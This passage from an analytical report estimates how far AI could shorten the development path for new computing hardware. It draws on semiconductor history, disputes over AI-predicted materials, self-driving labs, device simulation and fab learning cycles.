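The joint cells mostly cover device design, process integration and circuit design. These stages overlap heavily inside a company, and outsiders see only the beginning and the end. Even the high-k history doesn't separate them clearly, because the same engineers spent 2004 changing both the transistor's materials and the process for making it. Without inside information, one can only guess how long each stage took.

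The last column also limits what we can infer from the table about AI hardware. None of the transistor histories includes a software stage, because the new processors ran existing programs. Most of them end with chips for personal computers or phones, before any data center had installed the new transistors.

### Choosing the dates

The FinFET took 22 years counting from Hitachi's device, 14 from the Berkeley contract, 12 from the Berkeley paper and about 11 from Hu's visits to Intel. Gate-all-around transistors at Intel have an even wider range, with 37 years from Toshiba's device, 19 from Berkeley Lab's and seven or eight from Intel's own project. Sri Samavedam of the Belgian research center imec, quoted by SemiAnalysis, gives a rule of thumb that a concept usually takes about 20 years to go from demonstration to manufacturing. This fits the FinFET well if the count starts from Hitachi's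 1989 device.

An early demonstration may not even have led to the eventual product. In its 2006 device, Berkeley Lab grew the wires upward from the wafer by chemical means, whereas manufacturers deposit flat layers and etch most of the material away. The device showed that wrapping the gate all the way around the wire works, but others still had to develop almost all of the manufacturing process.

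End dates vary less, but they still matter. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates the commercial FinFET to 2012, a year later than most accounts. Samsung's gate-all-around process arrived in 2022 or 2024, depending on whether initial production counts. The standard a product must meet has also changed. Huff's *From the Lab to the Fab* traces the first transistor from an observed effect in December 1947 to manufacture in 1951, the shortest path of all. But Western Electric was making single components that were noisy, sensitive to humidity and noticeably different from one another, flaws that no chip with billions of transistors could tolerate.

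It is safest to start the historical count from the same event as the forecast. A forecast for a new laboratory result should be compared with the time earlier devices took from similar results, and a forecast for a device that already has a development team at a chipmaker with the time they took after getting such a team. Mixing the two starting points creates a false speedup. For example, dividing Intel's 37 years from first demonstration by its seven and a half years of development gives a speedup of almost five times without any help from AI.

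### Years in which nobody needed the device

When DARPA asked for sub-25-nanometer transistors in 1996, the industry was making them at 250 nanometers. Hu expected flat transistors to stop scaling well somewhere below 25 nanometers. Until then, a fin would have made manufacturing harder for little benefit, so the industry spent much of the FinFET's 22 years waiting for flat transistors to reach their limit.

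For high-k materials, the 12 years began only after a longer wait. In *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, Gargini (2023) recalls that Carver Mead of Caltech calculated in 1971 how thin the gate insulator could get before leakage became a problem. By 1991, Gordon Moore was asking what the industry would do about this limit, and Gargini dates the coordinated international effort to 1998. He says companies concentrate on the next three to five years, while university research typically runs at least ten years ahead of their needs.

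Other delays occur because a device depends on somebody else's work. Hu's original proposal to DARPA included a second transistor, built in a very thin film of silicon on top of an insulator. At the time, no supplier in the world could make wafers with a film that thin and uniform, and one managed it only about two years before Hu's 2011 interview. High-k gates likewise depended on atomic layer deposition. AI might shorten such delays by helping suppliers, but faster work on the device itself would not.

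The next table estimates how much of each total was active work, using rough ranges judged from the dates above. For the FinFET, the low figure assumes Intel needed about as long as it later did for RibbonFET, and the high figure counts every year from the Berkeley contract. For gate-all-around transistors, the low figure counts only Intel's own project, and the high figure adds earlier industry research, which *Intel to use Nanowire/Nanoribbon Transistors in Volume 'in Five Years'* (Cutress, 2020) described as already more than a decade old.

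| Case | Total years | Active work (estimate) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gates, from the start of the search | 12 | 10–12 | 83–100% |
| FinFET | 22 | 8–14 | 36–64% |
| Gate-all-around, Intel | 37 | 8–15 | 22–41% |
| EUV lithography | 33 | 22–30 | 67–91% |
| Phase-change memory | 42 | 12–16 | 29–38% |

The totals differ by a factor of three and a half, but the working time for the four devices is fairly consistent, at roughly 8 to 16 years. EUV took longer, despite impatient customers, because it needed new light sources, mirrors, masks and light-sensitive coatings all at once. A device that depends on a new machine of that kind should have a baseline closer to EUV's.

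The nanotube's 28 years are too hard to divide into active work and waiting. Laboratories worked on nanotubes throughout, but many companies made them a low priority, according to the magazine's history, and the public record does not show how many people kept working on them.

The split between work and waiting has a large effect on the estimated gain from AI. The middle of the FinFET range is 11 years of work and 11 of waiting. If AI had made the work twice as fast and the wait had stayed the same, the path would have taken 16.5 years instead of 22, a speedup of 1.33. The speedup could be even smaller, since a team that finishes early may wait longer for the old technology to reach its limits. If the need had been there from the start, AI would have shortened the path from 11 years to 5.5, a speedup of 2. Comparing the 5.5 years with the historical 22 gives a speedup of 4, but a factor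 of 2 in that figure comes from earlier demand rather than AI.

Demand for AI hardware now exists. TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to $60–64 billion, mainly to expand capacity for its newest process, according to 虎嗅网. An estimator can reasonably exclude most idle years from the baseline for a device that would clearly cut the cost or energy use of AI computing. The case for excluding them is weaker if the device's advantage appears only once silicon stops improving, because chipmakers have postponed that point many times.

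### Devices that never arrived

Every finished history in the table describes a device that reached production, so average development times leave out the years spent on methods that companies abandoned. During the search for metal gates, for example, many companies worked on full silicidation, which converts the silicon gate into a metal compound without changing the usual order of manufacturing steps. Nearly all of them, including Intel, had given it up by late 2006, according to Bohr and colleagues.

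Suppose laboratories demonstrate ten devices in the same year. Three reach volume production, after 12, 20 and 22 years, and after 30 years the other seven are either abandoned or still in the laboratory. The successes took 18 years on average, but a forecaster in the year of the demonstrations should have given each device a 30% chance of reaching volume production within 30 years. A forecast for a new device therefore needs both the chance that it reaches volume production and the time it will take if it does.

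AI could help more devices succeed without shortening the average time they take. If better simulation lets companies complete difficult devices they would once have dropped, those devices may take longer than the others and raise the average.

The successful devices (high-k gates, FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors) all kept the silicon channel and most of the industry's experience in making it. Nanotubes would replace that channel. David Fried of Lam Research, which makes manufacturing equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering in 2021 that the problems of forming uniform tubes looked insurmountable by silicon's standards, though he saw possible uses elsewhere in electronics. For a device that replaces silicon, eight to 16 years of work is closer to a minimum than a typical value. Unfinished cases should stay in the sample as "at least 28 years", because leaving them out makes new materials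 seem faster to develop than they are.

A device that reaches data centers may not stay there. Optane, a phase-change memory, would have counted as a successful arrival in a sample collected in 2018 but would probably count as a failure in one collected now, even though the engineering worked.

### A forecast and its outcome

In June 2020 Mike Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, said that nanoribbon or nanowire transistors would reach high-volume production within the next five years, an estimate he described as vague. Cutress, who reported the remark, noted that it might have referred to the whole industry, but took it as a hint about Intel and guessed that the company would reach high-volume production in 2023 or 2024.

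The deadline was June 2025. Samsung met it three years early if its initial production in 2022 counts as high volume. TSMC started volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, and Intel planned to reach high volume by the end of that year, so both were about half a year late. That is a good result for a five-year forecast. Cutress's more specific guess about Intel was at least a year too early.

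Hu's forecast was about as accurate over a longer period. In 2000, he said the FinFET would need about ten years to reach production, and he later joked that he was "off by one". But people remember his forecast because the FinFET succeeded. They don't retell the forecasts for nanotube transistors, whose expected dates have slipped repeatedly, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

Samsung's forecast was much less accurate, even though its device was closer to production. In May 2019 it expected the first trial designs in 2020 and volume manufacturing in late 2021. SemiAnalysis' *Samsung Foundry 3nm Gate All Around Process Node, 3GAE, Delayed* called the 2020 target a failure and quoted a chip-industry executive who thought production in 2024 was reasonable. If high-volume production did come in 2024, it took about five years instead of the planned two and a half. TSMC, by contrast, forecast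 in its 2024 annual report that volume production would start in the second half of 2025, and it met that date, but most of the development was already done when it made the forecast.

A company's published schedule is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much time AI saves. If Samsung had used AI and finished in late 2023, it would have been two years behind its plan but still earlier than it would probably have finished without AI.

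## Discovery and device design

Intel worked on high-k gates for about eight years before it had a complete working transistor. AI can now do some work of this kind in seconds, but much of the rest still requires furnaces, deposition tools and measuring instruments. The table divides the discovery and device design stages into six tasks.

| Task | What researchers do | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
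| Proposing a material or mechanism | Choose elements, a crystal structure or a physical effect to try | Computation |
| Simulating it | Calculate whether the material is stable and how a device made from it would behave | Computation |
| Making a sample | Heat powders together or deposit a thin film | Equipment |
| Measuring it | Identify the material with X-rays and test its electrical behavior | Equipment, then computation |
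| Building a single working device | Add metal contacts, insulation and patterned layers | Equipment, often shared |
| Fitting a model for circuit designers | Find formulas that reproduce the measured currents and voltages | Computation, once enough devices exist to measure |

Discovery covers the first five tasks. In device design, engineers return to simulation, build and measure small arrays, and then fit the model. Both stages take many rounds because a disappointing measurement usually means making another sample.

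AI can shorten each round or reduce the number of rounds. For example, a team that needs 12 rounds, each with one week of calculation and five weeks in the laboratory, would take 72 weeks. Instant calculation would cut this to 60 weeks, a speedup of 1.2. If better choices of what to make also halved the number of rounds, the work would take 30 weeks, a speedup of 2.4.

### Predicted materials

The largest claims concern proposing and simulating materials. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues presented GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which crystals are stable, in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023). They started from 48,000 crystals already identified as stable and reported 2.2 million new structures and a tenfold gain in the efficiency of discovery. That gain applies to the computer search and does not include laboratory work. The DeepMind team noted that making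 one such crystal can take months of experiments, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025).

In these calculations, a crystal is stable if no combination of other crystals made from the same atoms has lower energy. The calculations assume absolute zero and a perfectly ordered crystal, in which each element has its own positions. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, and the heat of a furnace favors this disorder. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* that 47% of the roughly 220,000 structures in the main database of measured inorganic crystals are disordered. When chemists make a predicted "new" compound, they may therefore get a disordered mixture they already know.

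Disorder was central to the criticism of GNoME. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten structures at random from the roughly 385,000 in GNoME's stable database and found a known counterpart for each, usually a more symmetrical crystal. Most of GNoME's versions differed because they gave separate positions to elements that would probably mix. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities.

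Researchers have disputed whether the materials made by A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, were new. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described the laboratory in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Robots mixed and heated powders and measured the product with X-rays, and software decided whether the attempt had succeeded and what to try next. The team reported 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days, and later two more with human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. They thought two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and they considered automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* separately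 compared the materials' geometry with the database of measured crystals and found close matches for all 43. The search took a few seconds, so checking for novelty need not slow a laboratory down.

The A-Lab team replied in January 2026 with *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026). After reanalyzing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also acknowledged that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The two sides still disagree about how many of the targets A-Lab made, largely because the corrected count accepts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. For a schedule estimate, the corrected result is still useful as a measure of how fast the robots made target compounds, about two a day, but not of how fast they can discover new materials.

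Later tests have used stricter definitions. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so. Eight formed, including two whose structures differed slightly from the predicted ones. Chemists had already reported three of the eight, and only three met the team's strictest standard for a new material. Most of the failures were disordered or separated into several substances.

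The same experiment also showed how to save laboratory time. The team identified three checks that need no new slow, conventional calculations: a low predicted chance of disorder, an energy below the stability limit, and atoms that would stay in place when they vibrate. Eleven of the 34 targets pass all three, including all eight successes. Making only those 11 would have cut the laboratory work by two thirds without losing any successes. But the team found this filter using the same 34 results, so it may work less well on the next batch.

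Success also depends on how well chemists understand the type of compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues compare two earlier tests, one in which 15 of 16 compounds from a familiar family formed as predicted, and another in which none of 15 new sulfides and selenides did.

The laboratory step can be quick. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) screened 4.4 million predicted structures and completed experiments on 24 of them in three days, heating the samples in two batches. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles. Of the remaining 16, seven matched the target, although only one was completely new.

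Estimates of how many predicted materials can be made vary widely. A machine-learning model in *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) classed 347,833 of GNoME's 554,054 most stable structures as makeable on structural grounds, but the paper identified only 17 that laboratories had recently made. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) cites predictions that most GNoME structures are prone to disorder. Newer systems have the same problem. MatterGen, a model that generates crystals with requested properties, came with one experimental demonstration, and *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) reports a later argument that the material produced belongs to a known disordered family. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, chemists first made that material in 1971.

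*Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age* (Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues, 2025) describes predictions as candidates for the laboratory, not discoveries. That distinction is also useful when estimating how far AI can shorten the path to deployment. The synthesis tests above checked only whether a compound forms, usually as a powder or a lump of metal. A computing device needs a thin film of the material that switches, stores or conducts as intended.

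### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory combines robots that run experiments with software that chooses the next one. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 33 comparisons of methods for choosing experiments. In the median comparison, the better method reached the same result with a sixth as many experiments. The reductions ranged from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 100. The largest came from a search for palladium films that conduct well without needing much heat during processing, a problem close to those in chipmaking.

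Most of these figures compare software with random or evenly spread sampling, which is not how experienced researchers work. In a simple search for the best synthesis temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten, making it about 1.3 times as efficient. The gain over people may be larger in harder problems. For a battery electrolyte, the review lists random search as 1.3 times as efficient as a human and software as six times as efficient as random search, which together imply that software was almost eight times as efficient as the human. Another study compared software with 50 expert chemists at choosing reaction conditions. The chemists did better over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the software was ahead on average.

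Only seven of the 33 comparisons came from physically running both sets of experiments. In most of the others, researchers replayed old data to see how quickly the software would have found the best result. One physical test involved films for perovskite solar cells, which are electronic devices but not computing devices. Within 85 sets of process conditions, the software found four times as many high-performing films as evenly spread sampling did.

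These figures count experiments and leave out the time needed to build a robotic laboratory and adapt it to a new kind of sample. Results in calendar time are rarer. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a catalyst search that took five weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks for conventional work. That twelvefold speedup relies on the estimate, and the team had equipment that could test 30 catalysts in two hours. Few laboratories can test 30 new transistors that quickly, because they have to build the transistors first.

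Robots have done well with electronic materials made in liquids. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a system called Rainbow carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting perovskite nanocrystals while tuning their color and brightness. A memory cell or transistor, however, usually needs several films deposited in a vacuum, with patterning and cleaning between them. Laboratories tend to do this with shared tools that people book in advance and load by hand. A robotic line could do this work, but it would be closer to a small fab than to a chemistry robot.

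Some experiments also require waiting. Di Gianluca and colleagues used several versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write analysis code, fit X-ray patterns and search the literature. They still had to hold some samples at 1,000°C for a week to find out whether the atoms would form an ordered arrangement.

### Faster device simulation

Before building a device, engineers simulate different shapes and sizes. Standard simulators divide the device into a fine mesh and solve equations for how charge moves at every point, which becomes very slow for large three-dimensional structures. A neural network trained on the results of such simulations predicts the result for a new design without solving the equations.

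*Mesh-Native Physics-Informed Graph Surrogates for TCAD-in-the-Loop Design Space Exploration* (2026) compares one of these networks with Sentaurus Device, a widely used commercial simulator, on FinFETs with several fins. The network takes less than a second per device, orders of magnitude faster than the simulator, even for large arrays that are too slow to simulate directly. The reported error is less than a volt, but the transistors themselves run on less than a volt, so this figure is weak evidence of accuracy. The network is therefore safest for ranking designs. It also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, which helps engineers choose the most informative designs to run in the full simulator.

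Designers can also use such a network to work backward from the desired performance to a design. *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (2026) gives an example with a gallium nitride diode. Engineers simulated 266 random versions of the structure that protects the diode's edge and trained a network on the results. An optimizer then used the network to find better designs without expert guidance. The 266 conventional simulations add to the total time, though a team with enough computers can run them in parallel.

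This approach works best for devices that engineers already understand. The network learns from a simulator, which needs the right equations and material properties. Engineers have both for FinFETs. In the imagined memory cell, the resistance may depend on how atoms move when a current heats the material, so researchers would have to make and measure many cells before they could simulate one reliably. The network would therefore help more with device design than with discovery.

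The benefit also depends on what the network predicts. *PCGD* (2026) explains that many substitutes for the simulator predict only the currents and voltages at a device's terminals. Circuit designers need only those values, so AI should speed up the last task in the table. Engineers trying to find out why a device leaks need to see the charge inside it, which requires a more detailed network or the original simulator.

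Faster simulation mainly saves time by reducing the number of devices that engineers have to build. A team that can simulate 10,000 designs instead of 50 might need to build fewer devices, because the best design it finds is more likely to work. If the simulations already run overnight while the laboratory works on the previous batch, finishing them in a second will not make the next batch start sooner.

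### Whether more candidates would help

The history of computing devices suggests that the main bottleneck comes after discovery. Merchant and colleagues write that the discovery of crystals has been "bottlenecked by expensive trial-and-error approaches", but the industry already has many ideas for new hardware. Engineers had demonstrated phase-change memory, gate-all-around transistors and carbon nanotube transistors before 2000. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year plan from university and industry researchers, discusses analog chips, photonic processors, brain-inspired chips and computing inside memory, all of which researchers were working on long before GNoME. A longer list of materials would not have helped much with high-k gates, because Intel's main obstacles were depositing the film well and replacing the silicon gate.

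More candidate materials will shorten the path only if some are easier to manufacture, and many searches don't select for that. *Low-Dimensional Materials* describes an AI-assisted search through more than 150,000 bulk crystals that identified 3,057 two-dimensional materials. Of these, 887 were missing from the reference databases and looked suitable for exfoliation, or peeling thin sheets off a crystal. Peeling works well for making laboratory samples, but a fab needs a film that covers a whole wafer evenly. A material that peels well may be very hard to grow as such a film.

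The same tools could, however, search for materials that suit a fab. Researchers could require elements that the fab already allows and deposition methods that its machines can perform. If the new layer goes above finished transistors, they could reject any material that must be processed above about 400°C, since higher temperatures can damage the wiring below. They could also favor materials that still work when the thickness or composition is slightly off. Prein and colleagues applied similar but simple limits to suit their own laboratory. From the structures that their model ranked as most likely to be makeable, they kept only oxides and removed toxic compounds and those containing platinum-group metals, which left about 500 candidates. *AI, agentic models and lab automation for scientific discovery* singles out design under manufacturing constraints as a use for which AI remains indispensable.

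Choosing a material that is easier to integrate could save more time than choosing one quickly. In the constructed 15-year path, process integration takes four years, or 16 learning cycles of three months each. A material that needs only ten cycles would save a year and a half, as much as doubling the speed of the three-year discovery stage. Even if the more careful choice added six months to discovery, the hardware would arrive a year earlier. This saving belongs in the speedup for process integration, and counting it under discovery as well would count it twice.

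This argument is plausible but largely untested. None of the teams above put an AI-selected material through a fab. Many problems appear only when the material goes through hundreds of other process steps, and companies rarely publish their failures, so AI models have little data for learning to predict these problems. Strict manufacturing limits may also exclude the materials with the greatest advantage over silicon. Still, if Intel had learned early from better simulation that high-k insulators work poorly with silicon gates, it could have looked for the insulator and the gate metals at the same time.

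### Estimated speedups for the two stages

Public records do not show how much of the time in these stages goes to each task, so the shares in the table are assumptions. The speedups are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Work | Share of old time | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing, simulating and fitting models | 25% | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Making and measuring samples | 40% | 1.3 | 2 | 6 |
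| Building and testing devices and small arrays | 35% | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Both stages together | 100% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

The low estimate, 1.3, uses the figure for samples from the simple temperature search, in which the software competed with human experts. It assumes that people still spend time checking AI's proposals and that AI does not speed up device building. This estimate suits a device with poorly understood physics, or one that needs slow and unusual equipment.

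The central estimate is a speedup of 2, which assumes that AI halves the number of samples researchers have to make. That reduction is closer to the 1.3-fold one measured against people in the simple case than to the median of six, and most of the comparisons behind that median were with much weaker methods. The filter from the 34-compound experiment would have saved more than half of the samples, but it has not been tested on new compounds. Better designs also let engineers build somewhat fewer devices, though each device takes as long as before. Further progress in AI reasoning would add little here unless it also reduced the laboratory work. Even if the computational tasks took no time, the central speedup would rise only from 2.0 to 2.1.

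The high estimate of about 4 applies the full factor of six to samples, which the electrolyte and catalyst results suggest is achievable for some materials. The estimate also assumes that laboratories automate much of the film deposition and device building that people now do by hand. A larger speedup would depend mainly on building and testing devices faster. If that took as long as before, the two stages together could run at most 2.9 times as fast, however fast the work on samples became.

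The two stages originally took five years of the 15-year path. With AI, they would take 3.9 years in the low case, 2.5 in the central case and 1.2 in the high case. If the other five stages were unchanged, the whole path would be 1.08, 1.20 or 1.34 times as fast.

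## Process integration

In the constructed 15-year path, process integration takes four years, longer than any other stage. Engineers spend most of that time waiting for test wafers, because they can't tell whether a new device fits a manufacturing process until they run it through one. AI can analyze each batch of wafers faster, but it saves more time if it reduces the number of batches.

### Fitting a two-dimensional transistor into a fab

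Transistors with atom-thin channels show why process integration takes so long. The channel is a sheet of a material such as molybdenum disulfide, about 0.7 nanometers thick, which is thin enough for a gate to control even when the transistor is very short. Laboratories have made such transistors for more than a decade, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel details progress on fabbing 2D transistors a few atoms thick* notes that the labs relied on small wafers, custom tools and fragile steps. Researchers could also pick out the best device on a sample a few centimeters across. Imec and its partners, including Intel and TSMC, are trying to make the transistors on the 300-millimeter wafers that modern fabs use.

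Good films of 2D materials normally grow at about 1,000°C, according to imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*. Imec wants to use transistors made from these films first as power switches, among the upper wiring or on the back of the wafer, where temperatures above 400°C would damage the transistors already in place. It therefore grows the film on one wafer and moves it to another at about 300°C, using a temporary carrier. Imec's *A 300mm platform for 2D material based MOSFET devices* reported that early transfers left stray particles, marks and chipped edges. By 2024, imec had a repeatable transfer that kept more than 99.5% of the film intact, though the extra steps may still raise costs and lower yield.

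Such a thin film is also very sensitive to contamination. *Dielectrics for Two-Dimensional Transition Metal Dichalcogenide Applications* (2024) explains that residue on the surface can change the film's electrical properties and degrade the transistor. Fab operators also worry that traces of an unfamiliar material will stay in a shared machine and spoil other wafers. An imec and KU Leuven paper, summarized in Semiconductor Engineering's *300mm Fab-Compatible Integration Flow for Planar 2D FETs* (2026), attributes some of its process choices to the fab's contamination rules.

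The gate insulator is also hard to deposit. Chipmakers build it up one atomic layer at a time, as they do for high-k gates, but the first layer needs free chemical bonds to attach to, and these sheets have almost none. For n-type transistors, imec first adds a seed layer of aluminum oxide. The seed layer works poorly on tungsten diselenide, the leading p-type material, so imec and TSMC stacked two sheets of it and oxidized the upper one, according to Semiconductor Today's *Imec presents record WSe2-based 2D-pFETs for extending logic technology roadmap* (2025).

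A seed layer makes the insulator effectively thicker, which weakens the gate's control. It also etches faster than the layers that protect the sheet (*Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*, 2026), so a later etching step can remove material that was meant to stay. Intel and imec used this property to remove the seed layer selectively, reducing the insulator's effective thickness from 2.5 to 1.5 nanometers (Scott, *Intel Foundry Research Tackles Major Obstacle in Delivering Power to Ever-Shrinking Transistors*, 2025). In the version that Semiconductor Today describes, the etch that opens the metal contacts also removes the seed layer. The contact etch therefore changes the gate as well, so the teams developing the contacts and the gate have to test their steps together.

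Contacts have been the main obstacle to making the transistors smaller. In silicon, engineers lower a contact's resistance by implanting other atoms around it, but implantation badly damages a sheet this thin. Laboratories have compensated with large contacts, which would take up too much room on a dense chip. In June 2026, ASML, TSMC and imec presented a process that reverses the usual order by making tungsten contacts first, then laying the sheet over them and putting the gate on top. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026) reports that they built both n-type and p-type transistors on one wafer, with 50 nanometers from one gate to the next, and that 94% of the transistors worked.

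That is a good research result but far from what a product needs. If failures were independent, a circuit of 100 such transistors would have a 0.2% chance of being fault-free, and an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Post-silicon era gets closer*, engineers still need a clean transfer at production speed, low-resistance contacts, controllable doping and data on long-term reliability.

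Imec first grew a two-dimensional material directly on a 300-millimeter wafer in 2018, according to *Imec reports for the first time direct growth of 2-D materials* (2018), so this work has already taken more than seven years. Forecasts for the remaining work differ widely. *TSMC, ASML, and Imec target 2D chip mass production in Taiwan* (Chuang, 2026) reports a target of mass production in five years. Tom's Hardware cites an industry roadmap that places transistor channels made of two-dimensional materials in 2034, and an imec expectation of about 2041. The dates may refer to different products, since imec plans to use the material first in simple power switches and much later in its densest logic.

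### The learning cycle

Engineers begin a learning cycle by deciding what to change. They usually divide a lot of up to 25 wafers into groups with different settings, and order new masks if the layout has changed. The fab processes the wafers and measures some of them along the way. At the end, engineers test the transistors electrically and cut up a few wafers to examine cross-sections under an electron microscope. They trace each fault to the step that probably caused it and plan the next lot.

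Processing the wafers takes most of the time. In a 2021 article republished by EMSNow, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, said that a finished wafer took about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, with up to 1,400 steps. Newer processes are no faster. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days, or 17 weeks, as typical for a 2nm wafer. Engineers often estimate the time from the number of masks. EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website, quotes a 2017 estimate of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, so a process with 80 layers would take 80 to 120 days.

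Wafers spend most of this time waiting in front of machines, so a fab can finish urgent lots much sooner by delaying others. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, hopes to make all its wafers faster by processing them one at a time instead of in batches. It promises 2nm wafers in 50 days, or 15 for urgent lots. Ishimaru of Rapidus presented a simulation from 2000 in which this approach cut processing time by 40% to 60%. Converge Digest (2025) reports that the company obtained its first transistor results 12 days after starting its first lot, but engineers can measure transistors before the wiring is finished. Rapidus does not plan mass production until 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* warns that single-wafer machines process fewer wafers per hour, which could make production slower.

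The constructed path assumes 16 learning cycles of 13 weeks each, with ten weeks for fabrication and three for analysis. The total is 208 weeks, or four years.

| Change | Cycles | Fabrication per cycle (weeks) | Analysis per cycle (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Stage speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | 3 | 208 | 1 |
| Instant analysis | 16 | 10 | 0 | 160 | 1.3 |
| Half as many cycles | 8 | 10 | 3 | 104 | 2 |
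| Instant analysis and half as many cycles | 8 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 2.6 |
| Fabrication shortened as Rapidus promises (50 days instead of 120) | 16 | 4.2 | 3 | 115 | 1.8 |

If fabrication took 17 weeks, as is typical for a 2nm wafer, the stage would last 320 weeks, or just over six years. Instant analysis would then make the stage only 1.2 times as fast, while halving the number of cycles would still make it twice as fast.

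Engineers can also save time with short test runs that include only some of the steps. Asselberghs of imec describes a simplified test layout of single transistors, which lets engineers compare materials and settings before building a circuit. If half of the 16 cycles are short runs with three weeks of fabrication, the stage takes 152 weeks instead of 208. Instant analysis then gives a larger speedup, 1.5, because analysis takes up half of each short cycle.

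A short run doesn't show the effects of the steps it leaves out. A contact that works well after a short run may fail when later steps heat it, so the team still needs full runs. Fabs have used short runs for decades, so a historical baseline probably includes them. An estimate of AI's effect should count only the additional short runs that AI makes possible.

### How AI reduces the number of experiments

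The best-known test of AI in process development is a game that researchers at the equipment maker Lam Research devised. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) asked people and algorithms to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Players chose 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and a simulator returned six measurements of the hole. To succeed, a recipe had to meet the target on all six, which only about three in 100,000 random recipes did.

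The score was the cost of reaching the target, at $1,000 per recipe plus $1,000 per batch of recipes. The best of three senior engineers spent $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress. The researchers ran each of three algorithms 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. They let one unsuccessful attempt continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

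The algorithms used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. They started with 32 random recipes and no information about etching, so they used much of their budget on hopeless recipes. The engineers knew roughly what each setting would do, so they progressed quickly at first, but they struggled later, when correcting one measurement tended to spoil another. The algorithms were better at this fine-tuning because they could vary many settings at once, while the engineers nearly always changed only one or two.

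Kanarik and colleagues then had the expert start the work and an algorithm finish it. The expert also narrowed the range of each setting, which made a random recipe about 90 times as likely to succeed. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median cost fell to $52,000, half what the expert needed alone. An earlier handover gave the algorithm too little information, and a later one wasted money on the expert's fine-tuning.

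The combined approach halved the cost but may have taken nearly as many batches as the expert alone. The engineers tested an average of four recipes per batch, at $5,000 per batch. At that rate, the expert's $105,000 would have paid for 21 batches. The algorithms tested one recipe per batch, at $2,000. If the expert's share of the combined approach's $52,000 was $20,000, for example, the expert ran four batches and the algorithm ran 16, for a total of 20. An algorithm that proposed several recipes per batch could save more time, perhaps at a higher cost.

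The game also covers only one step. Engineers can test an etch on a nearly bare wafer in far less than ten weeks, so better recipe searches mostly shorten the work between full runs. They reduce the number of full runs only if the recipes they find cause fewer problems in other steps.

### Process tuning since 2023

Lam Research reported in *AI for IC process technology development* (2023) that it was applying the study's lessons in its own development work. AI has also improved at choosing early experiments, where the algorithms did worst. Language models start with considerable knowledge of etching and deposition, so they might choose better than the 2023 algorithms did. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes a language-model agent that adjusts the rules for correcting mask patterns to compensate for the way light distorts small shapes. The agent has process manuals, layout-inspection tools and commercial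 software that calculates the result, and it records lessons from each trial. On two chip layers, its largest error was smaller than that of seven other methods. But the trials took place in software, so they provide little evidence of how well the agent would handle a real machine that drifts.

Work with physical equipment is less advanced. *An Automated Magnetron Sputtering Chamber for Ferroelectric Thin Film Deposition* (2026) describes a machine that deposits films that can store data as electrical polarization. Software chooses the settings for each film and learns from its measured properties, but a person still loads and removes the samples. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) applies similar software to cutting wafers into chips, a step that comes after the devices are complete.

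Engineers may resist a recipe that nobody can explain, as Kanarik and colleagues warned. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* reports a simple rule derived from an automated search for good gallium oxide films. A person who followed the rule, adjusting one setting at a time, came close to the software's best result after 58 runs. Such a rule could help engineers retune a process after moving it to another machine.

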